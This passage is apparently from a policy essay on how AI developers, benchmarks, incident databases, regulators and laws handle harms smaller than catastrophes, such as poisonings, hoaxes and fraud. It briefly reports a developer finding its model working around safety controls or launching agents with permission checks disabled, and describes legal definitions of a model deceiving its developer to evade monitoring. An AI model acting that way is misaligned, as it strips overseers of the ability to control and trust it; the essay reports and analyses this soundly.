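Critics of the focus on catastrophes can fairly object that the most important numbers are guesses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and they had little history to guide them on risks such as misaligned AI.

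Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used far stricter definitions of catastrophe, one of which required 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is reassuring about the general scale, but a tenfold difference is enough to reverse many decisions about where to spend money.

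Uncertainty about the exponent doesn't necessarily weaken the case for focusing on large events. Suppose that exponents of 2.1 and 2.4 are equally likely. Events with more than 1,000 deaths account for 63% of expected deaths if the exponent is 2.1 and 16% if it is 2.4. Their overall share is 52%, higher than the simple average of about 40%, because the average event kills 110 people in the first case and 35 in the second, so the first case contributes more to the total. A developer unsure how heavy the tail is should therefore plan for a heavier one than a simple average suggests.

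HSE gives similar advice about missing evidence. It does not treat "absence of evidence of risk" as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be some evidence. The same applies to smaller harms. If nobody has tested how much a model helps with poisoning, the lack of a worrying result is not evidence about the risk.

### Harms that are certain to happen

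Smaller harms are easier to study because they happen often. A developer that introduces a precaution against a common harm can find out fairly soon whether it works. It may never learn whether a precaution against a pandemic did any good, since there would probably have been no pandemic that year anyway. Money spent on common harms is therefore more likely to produce measurable results.

Defenders of the focus can reply that common harms don't need elaborate tests before release because a company can observe them, respond, and improve. That is a good reply for harms that are minor, easy to notice and easy to reverse, but it is less convincing for deaths, especially when the victims' families and doctors may not know that a model was involved.

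The cost of a test matters more here than the ranking of harms. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit when a risk is close to intolerable. By that standard, a developer should be willing to pay at least £1.65 million for a test it expects to prevent one death. It is hard to estimate whether a given test would prevent a death, but a few days of work by toxicologists or vets would cost far less than that.

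A developer could pay for a test of less severe harms and still spend most of its testing budget on catastrophes. Developers may learn less from another evaluation of pandemic risk than from the first serious test for a different harm.

### Resilience

Another objection is that focusing on dangerous capabilities draws attention to the model and away from the people it might harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. In this debate, resilience means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

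Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one developer's tests can give the public only limited protection, because an attacker can switch to another developer's model. A hospital that recognises poisoning quickly, or a railway that can check a bridge by camera, is safer whichever model the attacker used, even if they used none.

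The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* applies this thinking to policy. The essay responds to a writer who believes that AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas and that governments should be able to restrict what companies release. It sets out the drawbacks of these powers and discusses ways to improve resilience without them. It also examines why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for its own argument, because resilience measures protect no one if nobody funds them, whereas developers can start testing immediately.

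Resilience also has limits against the worst events. A health system that copes well with ten poisonings may collapse in a pandemic, and developing vaccines and adding hospital beds takes time. Tests and restrictions can provide some of that time. Kapoor and colleagues themselves write that slowing change "can buy valuable time", although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their claim that resilience is the *most* neglected defence is hard to check, and it comes from the announcement of STABL, their new research organisation, which plans to work on resilience.

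Testing and resilience don't have to compete for funding, since developers pay for most of the tests, and governments, hospitals and businesses would pay for most resilience measures. Testing can also improve resilience, because a poison centre or a veterinary service can prepare better if it knows which kinds of harm new models make easier, and developers are in the best position to find out.

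## What other tests and incident records measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all test their models for harms that their frontier safety frameworks leave out. Most of these tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and the companies publish the results alongside their tests for catastrophic risks. After release, evidence of these harms comes from the companies' monitoring of their users, databases of press reports and, in a few cases, legally required reports.

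### Refusal tests in the system cards

Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, including targeted violence and illegal substances, and measured how often the answer did not help with the harm. This "harmless response rate" was 94.67% through the developer interface with no added instructions. It was 99.53% on the consumer website, where the model has standing instructions for handling such requests.

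The model failed about eleven times as often in the first setting. Anthropic ran both tests without the automated checks and monitoring it uses in production, so users should get harmful help less often than in either test.

A single average for 16 areas can hide a weakness in one of them. If each area had the same number of prompts, and every failure on the website fell in one area, the model would fail about 7.5% of the prompts in that area and still score 99.53% overall.

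Some of the failures are also debatable. In one case, the model declined to give the drug dose a user asked for but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively and counted many answers like this as failures, even though they discouraged drug use. A doctor might say some of these answers prevented harm.

For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, and another Claude model plays that user over several turns. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports these results for two areas in which a single victim is enough to make the harm serious:

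| Area and setting | Single requests: harmless answers | Long conversations: appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, developers' interface | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Child safety, consumer website | 99.98% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, developers' interface | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |
| Suicide and self-harm, consumer website | 100% | 94% (± 7) |

One poor reply is enough to fail a whole conversation, so the drop from 99.30% to 60% is less alarming than it looks. If each conversation had ten replies and each reply had an independent 95% chance of being appropriate, about 60% of conversations would pass. Anthropic also uses different marking criteria for each area, so the child safety and suicide figures can't be compared with each other.

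The experts who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive, but they are the weaknesses that would matter most in a case like the one James Gates alleges, in which a user confides in a chatbot for months.

The samples of long conversations can be small. Anthropic's new test for covert influence campaigns has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. A model that fails a scenario a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten conversations.

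OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests modelled on difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, because those models had nearly reached the maximum score on its older tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Astra matched or improved on its predecessor across these tests, which shows progress on hard cases but not how often ordinary users encounter errors.

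One group of OpenAI's tests uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals that the user may intend harm, but the conversation as a whole can. The same problem makes poisoning hard to test for. OpenAI also runs these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and it reports significant gains on all of them. A developer worried about domestic violence would want tests like these, although they measure the model's replies and not what users do afterwards.

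Google's published figures are the hardest to interpret, because the company reports only how much a score has changed. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the score for breaking text safety rules is 1.17 percentage points worse than the previous model's. That could mean a rise from 1% to 2.17%, which would more than double the number of failures, or from 30% to 31.17%, which would barely change the number. Google says its staff reviewed the failures and found that nearly all were either marking errors or not egregious. It has also changed the tests between model cards, so readers can't add up the score changes.

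The companies' newest cards still cover these harms. Anthropic kept its section on safeguards and harmlessness in November, according to the chapter list in Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Developers therefore do other safety work, and anyone can check much of it. But none of these cards sets a limit on refusal scores that would trigger stronger safeguards, as a capability threshold does. The closest equivalent is Google's launch requirements for child safety, which Gemini 3.7 Flash met.

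### From refusals to harm prevented

A simple formula shows how much information is missing between a refusal rate and the harm it prevents:

Harms prevented = D × r × (a − b)

Here *D* is the number of requests from people who might do harm, and *r* is the share that the model refuses. The chance that such a person does harm is *a* if the model answers and *b* if it refuses. A refusal test estimates *r*, but not *D*, *a* or *b*.

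Suppose a model receives 1,000 such requests and refuses 99% of them. If 10% of the people asking would do harm with an answer and 9.5% would do harm without one, the refusals prevent about five harms. If only 2% would do harm without an answer, the refusals prevent about 79, even though the refusal rate is the same. For someone who will inject a drug anyway, harm may even be more likely after a refusal, because it withholds advice that would have made the injection safer.

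The value of b depends partly on what else is available. If one model refuses a person's request, that person can try a search engine or another company's model, and the developer can't see this in its own records. An uplift trial could help estimate the difference between a and b, but the refusal sections of the three cards include none.

When developers do discuss uplift, they rely on argument rather than measurement. In some long conversations about child safety, Mythos 5.1 gave specific information about how offenders behave. Anthropic concludes that this would not give offenders meaningful uplift, because child-protection literature is equally detailed. That is plausible, and nobody could ethically test it directly. But the argument has the same weakness as OpenAI's argument about the Florida shooting, because public information can be easier to use when it comes from a chatbot.

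### Google's first results for a lower threshold

Developers usually test smaller harms only by checking whether the model refuses. The lower CBRN level in Google's framework, which covers "significant but not severe" harm, is an exception. Google DeepMind reports with "reasonable confidence" that Gemini 3.7 Flash has not reached this level, because the model lacks the expert knowledge and practical depth to help with every stage of the attacks the company prioritises.

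According to the same card, the model has reached the alert threshold for the Critical level, which concerns severe harm. In two scenarios, some of the experts who probed the model obtained accurate, usable information about every stage. However, average scores were modest, and the experts had to steer the model towards certain details.

The two results are hard to reconcile, because a model that is close to helping with severe harm should already have passed the level for lesser harm. Both levels use the same reference scenarios, so those shouldn't explain the discrepancy. Google may have set the alert threshold very low, or it may measure the two levels differently. Readers can't tell without definitions of "significant" and "severe".

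The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much attention the lower level now receives. For CBRN, the assessment of the Critical level takes up about five pages and that of the lower level about one. For the danger that a model might evade oversight, the Critical level gets about two pages and the lower level about four.

### Public benchmarks

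Researchers outside the companies have built much broader tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, grouped under 20 headings. Only one heading covers catastrophic and existential risks. Six others cover ordinary harmful content, such as privacy breaches, hate and help with crime, and each has five subdivisions. Eight more cover sectors, including healthcare, finance and infrastructure, but farming does not have its own heading.

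The benchmark contains tens of thousands of data points. For harmful requests, the main score is the share that draw a harmful response, so lower is better. Nearly all the models did well on ordinary content and on the sector tests, but much worse on the newer risks, such as autonomous action, scientific misuse and loss of control.

One might expect the opposite from the frameworks' focus on catastrophes. Tong and colleagues suggest that researchers defined and examined ordinary harms first, so developers have had years to train their models to handle them. If refusals were all that mattered, people would be better protected from the smaller harms than from the large ones.

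Tong and colleagues think that current defences mostly filter surface wording and don't detect the intent behind it. A model that has learned to decline questions that sound criminal may answer someone who means to poison a relative but asks questions that sound like a nurse's. That model would still score well on a benchmark of obviously harmful requests.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched a simpler benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. Its first version sorted prompts into 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, suicide and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons kept about 12,000 of the prompts secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. AILuminate grades each system from Poor to Excellent, and a system gets the top grade only if it gives an unsafe answer less than 0.1% of the time. That standard is demanding, but the benchmark measures the same thing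 as the companies' own refusal tests.

No list of prompts can cover every use of a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what such a system can do depends on the context and the tools connected to it.

### Government testers

Two government bodies do the best-known official testing, and the remit of one, Britain's AI Security Institute, includes ordinary crime. When the British government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

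Fraud and child abuse usually harm people one at a time, so counting the victims of a single incident would miss the harms the team works on. But the government described the team's task as research, not as a test that models must pass before release, and the institute can't stop a company from releasing a model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a narrower focus. When the Commerce Department created it from the former US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include poisonings, fraud or hoaxes.

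Other outside testing also mostly follows the frameworks' categories. Google describes independent external testing in its sections on CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself and uses outside evaluators' findings in its decisions about systemic risks. The public therefore depends more on companies' tests of their own models for the smaller harms, although independent benchmarks provide a partial check.

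### Monitoring and misuse reports

Once a model is in use, its developer can see things that no test reveals. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of misuse, and investigators examine suspicious accounts and look for links between them. OpenAI also reviews activity outside its own services. When it confirms an incident, it investigates the cause, scope and effects, and may later review what it could have done better.

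Outsiders see a small selection of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic occasionally publish reports about users they have banned, usually as case studies. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000.

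That case is a good example of mid-severity harm. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's threshold for a catastrophe. Through monitoring, Anthropic noticed the attacks and banned the accounts, but only after there were victims.

Such reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is, because the companies choose which cases to publish and don't know what they have missed. The companies also can't observe people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. The section on monitoring and account enforcement in Google's Argon report is less than a page long.

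### Two databases of incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on reports that anyone can submit, typically news articles. Editors decide whether each report describes an actual or near harm that someone has linked to an AI system, so an entry can rest on an allegation. They also group reports about the same event.

The OECD's monitor mainly uses software that scans news from around the world, picks out articles that seem to describe harm from AI, and groups them into incidents. The software finds more cases but can make mistakes that a careful editor might catch. It can also only repeat what journalists have concluded, and in the case of the picture that stopped the trains at Lancaster, it remained uncertain whether AI was involved.

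Neither database has a severity threshold, so both can record a single death, a closed railway line or a fraud with one victim. This makes them the broadest public record of mid-severity harm. But both depend on press coverage, so they include a 90-minute train delay that comes with a striking picture and miss a poisoning that a doctor mistakes for an illness.

### Why the counts are not rates

Measuring how dangerous something is requires a rate, which is the number of harms divided by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened. Neither database has the denominator. If recorded incidents rise from 100 to 300 in a year while chatbot use also triples, each conversation is as likely to lead to a recorded incident as before. If use only doubles, each conversation is 50% more likely to lead to one.

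Even that calculation assumes that the same fraction of harms gets recorded each year. A harm enters a database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and writes about it. If each of these steps has a 50% chance, the database contains one harm in eight. If journalists become more interested in AI and the chance that somebody writes about the harm rises to 75%, the count goes up by half even if the number of harms stays the same.

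Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed from the overlap between two samples. Applied to two incident databases that both rely on the news, this method gives too low a total, because the databases tend to miss the same unreported cases. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 50 appear in both. The second database includes half of the first one's incidents. If it includes half of all incidents, there are about 400 in total. This calculation assumes that incidents in the first database are no more likely than others to appear in the second.

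Developers are better placed to calculate rates because they know how many conversations their models have, and they already publish some. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety controls, or starting other AI agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A developer could also take a random sample of customers' conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and publish the share in which someone seeks help to hurt a particular person. This would give a rate of dangerous requests, but the developer would need to know what those people did next to calculate a rate of harm.

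### Whether one death must be reported

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps because it doesn't depend on press interest. Whether a developer must report a single death linked to a chatbot varies by jurisdiction.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law gives the term four meanings:

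- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

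California's SB 53 ordinarily doesn't require a developer to report a death that occurs because a user acted on a chatbot's answer. A single death is reportable if it results from stolen model weights or from the developer losing control of the model. Such a death doesn't involve stolen weights, and the harm falls far short of the 50 victims in the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a model that ignored its instructions, but the phrase more naturally describes a system that escapes human direction than one that gives a bad answer.

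If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline doesn't extend reporting to ordinary chatbot conversations, because it applies only to events that already meet one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident.

The European Union defines serious incidents by the harm they cause rather than by how the model failed. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes, including death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that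 follow it.

| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One person dies after a user acts on a chatbot's answer | Normally no report | Report within 10 days, if the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model led to the death |
| One person dies because a developer lost control of its model | Report within 15 days | Report within 10 days |
| One person suffers serious harm to their health after a user acts on a chatbot's answer | Normally no report | Report within 15 days, on the same condition |
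| Critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, but nobody is hurt | Report only if the event meets one of the four definitions | Report within 2 days, on the same condition |

A single death can be reportable in the EU, but the words "directly or indirectly" leave room for dispute. If a murderer asked a chatbot three questions that any encyclopedia could have answered, the developer might reasonably deny that the answers led to the death. Whether to report the death depends on uplift, or how much the chatbot helped the killer, which the developer has probably never measured for that kind of harm. The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and it may never learn this if neither the police nor the family discovers that the killer used a chatbot.

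SB 53 exempts reports to California from the state's public records law, so the public may not see them. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

Developers may hold fuller records than any of these regulators. OpenAI writes that its incident response plan covers various kinds of safety incident, including those it must report by law. Its staff first decide whether an event is an incident and how severe it is, then check whether a law requires a report. A death that OpenAI investigates under this plan could therefore appear in the company's files and in a report to Brussels, but not in California's records.

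## Which laws and agencies deal with the smaller harms

Police, poison centres, vets and courts dealt with poisonings, livestock disease and hoaxes long before chatbots existed, and most of them can act when a harm has only one victim. People who defend the focus on catastrophes can therefore argue that developers should test for disasters that no court could put right and leave the rest to existing institutions. How well this works depends on when those institutions act and whether any of them can tell that an AI model made a harm more likely.

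| Institution | What makes it act | Before or after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors | Evidence of a crime or an attempt | Usually after |
| Poison centres | A call from the public or a doctor | After exposure, often in time for treatment |
| US chemical-security officials | Until July 2023, a site's stock of dangerous chemicals; now, a company's request for help | Before |
| US food-defence rules | The size and type of a food business | Before |
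| Veterinary authorities | A suspected case of a listed disease | After the first infections |
| Civil courts | A claim by someone who says they were harmed | After |
| Online safety regulators | Signs that a platform has neglected its duties | Usually after |

### Poisoning and the criminal law

To convict someone of attempted murder, American prosecutors generally have to prove that the person intended to kill and took a real step towards doing it. Prosecutors dropped the case against James Gates's wife partly because they could not prove such a step. A chat log may be good evidence of intent, but asking questions usually counts only as preparation. Requiring a real step also protects people who ask about poisons for innocent reasons.

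Police can step in earlier when people plan a crime together. Two people who agree to poison a third may be guilty of conspiracy before either has done much to carry it out. Someone who works out the same plan with a chatbot has not agreed with another person, so conspiracy law doesn't apply. The chatbot's developer is unlikely to be guilty of anything, because an accomplice normally has to know about the crime and mean to help.

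Poison centres advise the public and doctors by telephone. American centres also send their case records to the National Poison Data System, which has a category for malicious poisoning, so a large rise in recognised cases could show up there. But a centre can recommend treatment without knowing where a poisoner got the idea, and it hears about a poisoning only if somebody suspects one.

### Chemical security since July 2023

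Controls on dangerous chemicals apply before anyone is hurt, but the main American programme for securing the places that hold them has ended. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up this programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in 2007. By 2023 it classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These sites had to meet 18 security standards, accept inspections and have their staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

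Officials chose sites for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme mainly by the quantity and concentration of the chemicals each site held. That is a kind of severity threshold, and it made sense for a programme meant to prevent mass casualties, but it meant that CFATS never offered much protection against a poisoning at home.

The programme lapsed even though the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on July 26, 2023, and the programme's legal authority ran out two days later. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked the renewal, said that "nobody will notice", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. The chairman of the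 House homeland security committee said "I guess we'll find out this way" about the possible effects of ending the programme, which he had asked GAO to study.

Three years later, nobody knows how the lapse affected security. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed this. GAO tried to use the programme's old records but judged them too unreliable because of the way the agency now keeps them. Representatives of six chemical companies and three trade associations all named the loss of watchlist checks as their biggest security problem since the lapse, though GAO warns that so small a group can't represent the whole industry.

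In at least one further attempt to restore CFATS, a chemical distributors' association told the trade publisher 3E that it had worked with a member of Congress on an amendment to the annual defence bill. The programme was still defunct when GAO reported in September 2026. The agency that ran it still offers voluntary help such as training and guidance, but its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and it has stopped most of its on-site assessments.

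GAO recommended that DHS at least offer watchlist checks to companies that want them. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. It also reported that of about 500,000 people checked, 13 were on the watchlist. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each match, not counting what companies spent. A match doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, and nobody knows how many people the checks deterred from applying. Still, Congress and DHS have some numbers to use when debating the programme's value, while no such numbers exist for the effect of chatbots on poisoning.

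### What the food-defence rule leaves out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule against deliberate food contamination concentrates on the worst cases, as the AI frameworks do. *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) requires food companies to look for the points where an attacker could cause "wide scale public health harm", protect those points, and keep a written plan. According to the agency's fact sheet, *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*, the rule covers 3,400 firms with 9,800 facilities. It exempts farms and animal food, and it frees businesses that average less than $10 million a year in food sales from most of its requirements.

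The rule also leaves out attacks by disgruntled employees, customers and competitors. FDA explains that such people usually want to damage a company's reputation, so the effects on public health tend to be small. It adds that they strike wherever is convenient, so stopping them would mean "restricting access to nearly all points in the food system".

FDA's cost estimates show how heavily the largest attacks weigh in this decision. The agency calculated how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost to producers:

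| Type of attack | Attacks the rule would need to prevent |
|---|---|
| Similar to past deliberate contamination in the United States | 28 to 48 a year |
| As many casualties as a major historical outbreak of foodborne illness | One or two a year |
| Terrorist attack with thousands of deaths | One every 270 to 460 years |

At the low estimate of its costs, the rule would have to prevent 28 ordinary attacks a year, or one catastrophe every 460 years, to pay for itself. This implies that FDA valued the damage from one catastrophe at about 13,000 times the damage from one ordinary attack (28 × 460). The high estimate gives nearly the same ratio. If the figures are right, preventing one catastrophe in three centuries could pay for the rule, but preventing ordinary attacks probably never would. FDA said a catastrophe is unlikely but did not estimate the probability.

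The two kinds of attack overlap more than the table suggests. In 2013 a contract worker in Japan contaminated frozen food at the plant where he worked. At least 2,843 people fell mildly ill, and the company recalled 6.4 million packages. FDA believes he probably wanted to hurt the company, not the public, which would make him the kind of attacker its rule leaves out. The agency points out that the rule's protections would still hinder such a person if he struck at a protected point. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse of AI can likewise hinder lesser misuse.

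The FDA explains its exclusions better than most AI developers do. It published its reasoning, took more than 200 public submissions and answered the objections one by one. For food fraud, such as bulking out a product with a cheaper ingredient, it names the other regulations that apply. It argues that because such fraud happens regularly, companies should handle it through their everyday safety controls. Readers can therefore see which excluded harms have their own rules.

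Its main reason for leaving out small attacks is that guarding nearly every point in the food system would be enormously expensive. That reason doesn't apply to AI testing, because a basic test of a model is cheap.

### Farms

The US Department of Agriculture announced a National Farm Security Action Plan in July 2025. Its press release, *Farm Security is National Security* (2025), presents the plan as an answer to "urgent threats from foreign adversaries". According to CSA News' *USDA releases action plan for farm, research security* (2025), the plan also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and weak supply chains as threats. K&L Gates' *USDA Launches National Farm Security Action Plan* (2025), a law firm alert, counts seven areas of work in the plan, including farmland ownership, food aid fraud and the supply chain.

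The plan treats agriculture as part of national security, which may bring the sector money and attention. It lists tasks for the department, but it doesn't impose rules on farms or AI developers. Its emphasis on foreign adversaries is also too narrow, since an outbreak costs farmers just as much when a local person starts it or it occurs naturally.

Ordinary animal health law applies whatever the cause of an outbreak. Farmers and vets must report signs of certain diseases, and officials can then restrict the movement of animals and order slaughter. But this response can come too late. In 2001, foot-and-mouth disease had already spread widely in Britain before anyone diagnosed it.

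### Two hoax laws and a picture of a bridge

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States and Britain both made it a specific crime to fake certain attacks. Britain did so within weeks, in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Under its section on *Hoaxes involving noxious substances or things*, a person who tries to make anyone in the world believe that a dangerous substance is present can go to prison for up to seven years. Bomb hoaxes were already a crime under a 1977 law, according to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes*.

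Congress passed the American statute in December 2004. *False information and hoaxes*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, reproduces it. The law applies when someone deliberately gives believable false information that a listed crime has happened, is happening or will happen. The list covers serious crimes, including those involving biological and chemical weapons, explosives and terrorism. The penalty is up to five years in prison, up to 20 if someone is seriously injured, and up to life if someone dies. A court must order the offender to repay local governments and rescue services for the emergency response, and anyone else who had to pay for part of it can sue.

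Neither law requires a minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so both cover hoaxes that no AI framework would. But neither seems to cover the picture that stopped trains at Lancaster by showing a damaged railway bridge. The picture suggested that an earthquake had caused the damage, and an earthquake is not a crime. It also involved no bomb or dangerous substance. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a broader offence of sending a message the sender knows to be false, but only if the sender intends it to cause physical harm or more than trivial psychological harm. Someone who made the picture as a joke could say they intended neither.

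Federal prosecutors don't often use the American statute. TRAC counted 18 prosecutions and four convictions in roughly the first six months of the 2026 fiscal year, up to March. These figures leave out cases under state law, and a prosecution may take longer than six months to end in a conviction. Even a small number of cases can matter a great deal, because a few serial callers seem to have made many of the hoax calls to American schools.

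A pending U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* (2025), would extend the statute to swatting by rewriting the main offence to penalise false communications that cause an emergency response. The announcement from Senator Rick Scott's office, *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Crack Down on “Swatting” Crimes* (2025), describes the bill's target as false information about a crime, so the bill probably still wouldn't cover the bridge picture. The House version was only a proposal in May 2026, according to WSMV's *A Tennessee congressman introduced a federal bill to crack down on fake emergency calls* (2026).

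All of these laws apply to the person who carries out the hoax. A prosecutor has to show what that person intended, but not how they made the picture or wrote the message.

### What a lawsuit against a developer must prove

Civil courts come closest to asking how much a model contributed to an injury. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their injury. In a product liability claim, they have to prove that the chatbot is a product and that a defect or the lack of a necessary warning caused the injury. Each point need only be more likely than not, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial, but Gates would still have to prove first that somebody poisoned him.

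Several of these points are unresolved for chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a death go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would resolve one of these points by classifying AI systems as products, but people suing under it would still have to prove causation.

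Causation is hard to prove when another person committed the crime. Courts often hold that a company isn't responsible for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime unless it should have foreseen that crime. In California, where Gates is suing, the company's conduct must also have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it generally isn't one if the same harm would have happened anyway. Researchers study a similar question in uplift trials, but for a group of people instead of one person.

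When a model makes a common crime slightly more successful, victims may be unable to prove in court that the model caused their harm. In the earlier example, criminals attempt a crime 10,000 times a year, and a model raises their success rate from 40% to 42%. Of the 4,200 victims, 200 would have escaped without the model, but nobody knows which 200. The chance that the model made the difference for any given victim is therefore less than 5%. If the statistics are the only evidence, all 4,200 would lose, because none could show that the model more likely than not made the difference. With only that kind of evidence, a victim could win only if the model had more than doubled the success rate.

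If a model raises the success rate of a very rare crime from 0% to 2%, every victim could blame the model. Lawsuits are therefore best at detecting a model's contribution to crimes that were almost impossible before, which developers already test for, and worst at detecting a small contribution to a common crime.

Good evidence about an individual can outweigh the statistics. A chat log might show that a user had looked elsewhere, failed, and succeeded only after the chatbot explained something. Courts can order a company to hand over logs and internal test results, which no journalist or incident database can do. Under one California test for defective design, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that expected to face this test would have a reason to measure the risks beforehand, but it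 might also decide that a bad result would help the claimant.

### The Grok inquiries

Regulators can act faster than courts. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Grok was built into the social network X, where the images spread. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, and within days X announced new restrictions on editing pictures of real people. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation into X on January 26.

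Ofcom and the European Commission could act without first counting 50 victims because British and European law gives large platforms duties to deal with illegal content. Ofcom also examined whether X had assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, and the Commission examined whether X had done so before adding Grok's features in the EU. These checks are the closest these institutions come to a pre-release test for a harm with one victim, although the inquiries began only after people had been harmed.

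The Grok case was easier for regulators than a poisoning. Grok made the images itself, so nobody needed an uplift trial to see what it had contributed. The images also appeared in public, on a platform that regulators already supervised, whereas a private conversation about poison leaves them much less to see. Even so, Ofcom said it could not investigate whether the stand-alone version of Grok had created illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot.

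### Who measures the model's part

The division-of-labour argument holds for punishment and response. Prosecutors can charge a poisoner, a vet can spot a sick herd, and a court can make a hoaxer pay for the fire engines without knowing whether the person used AI or how much AI contributes to such harms.

Unlike kitchen knives, AI models become more capable every few months. If they begin to make poisonings or attacks on farms more common, somebody needs to notice and tell the developer, but none of these institutions routinely measures whether models are having that effect. Poison centres and vets record what happened to the patient or the animal. Prosecutors look at intent. The food rule requires companies to consider an attacker's ability to contaminate their products, but a dairy company can't test what a new model adds to that ability. Courts may examine a model's contribution in the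 few cases that reach a judgment. The criminal misuse team at Britain's AI Security Institute might also examine it, but only as research.

Developers could supply the missing measurements, and some agencies already have the power to act on them. The FDA, for example, can order food companies to review their defence plans in response to a new vulnerability or a credible threat. A finding that a model gave real help to someone contaminating food could be a reason for such an order, but a developer would first have to run the test and share the result with the agency.

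## Whether the gaps make one another worse

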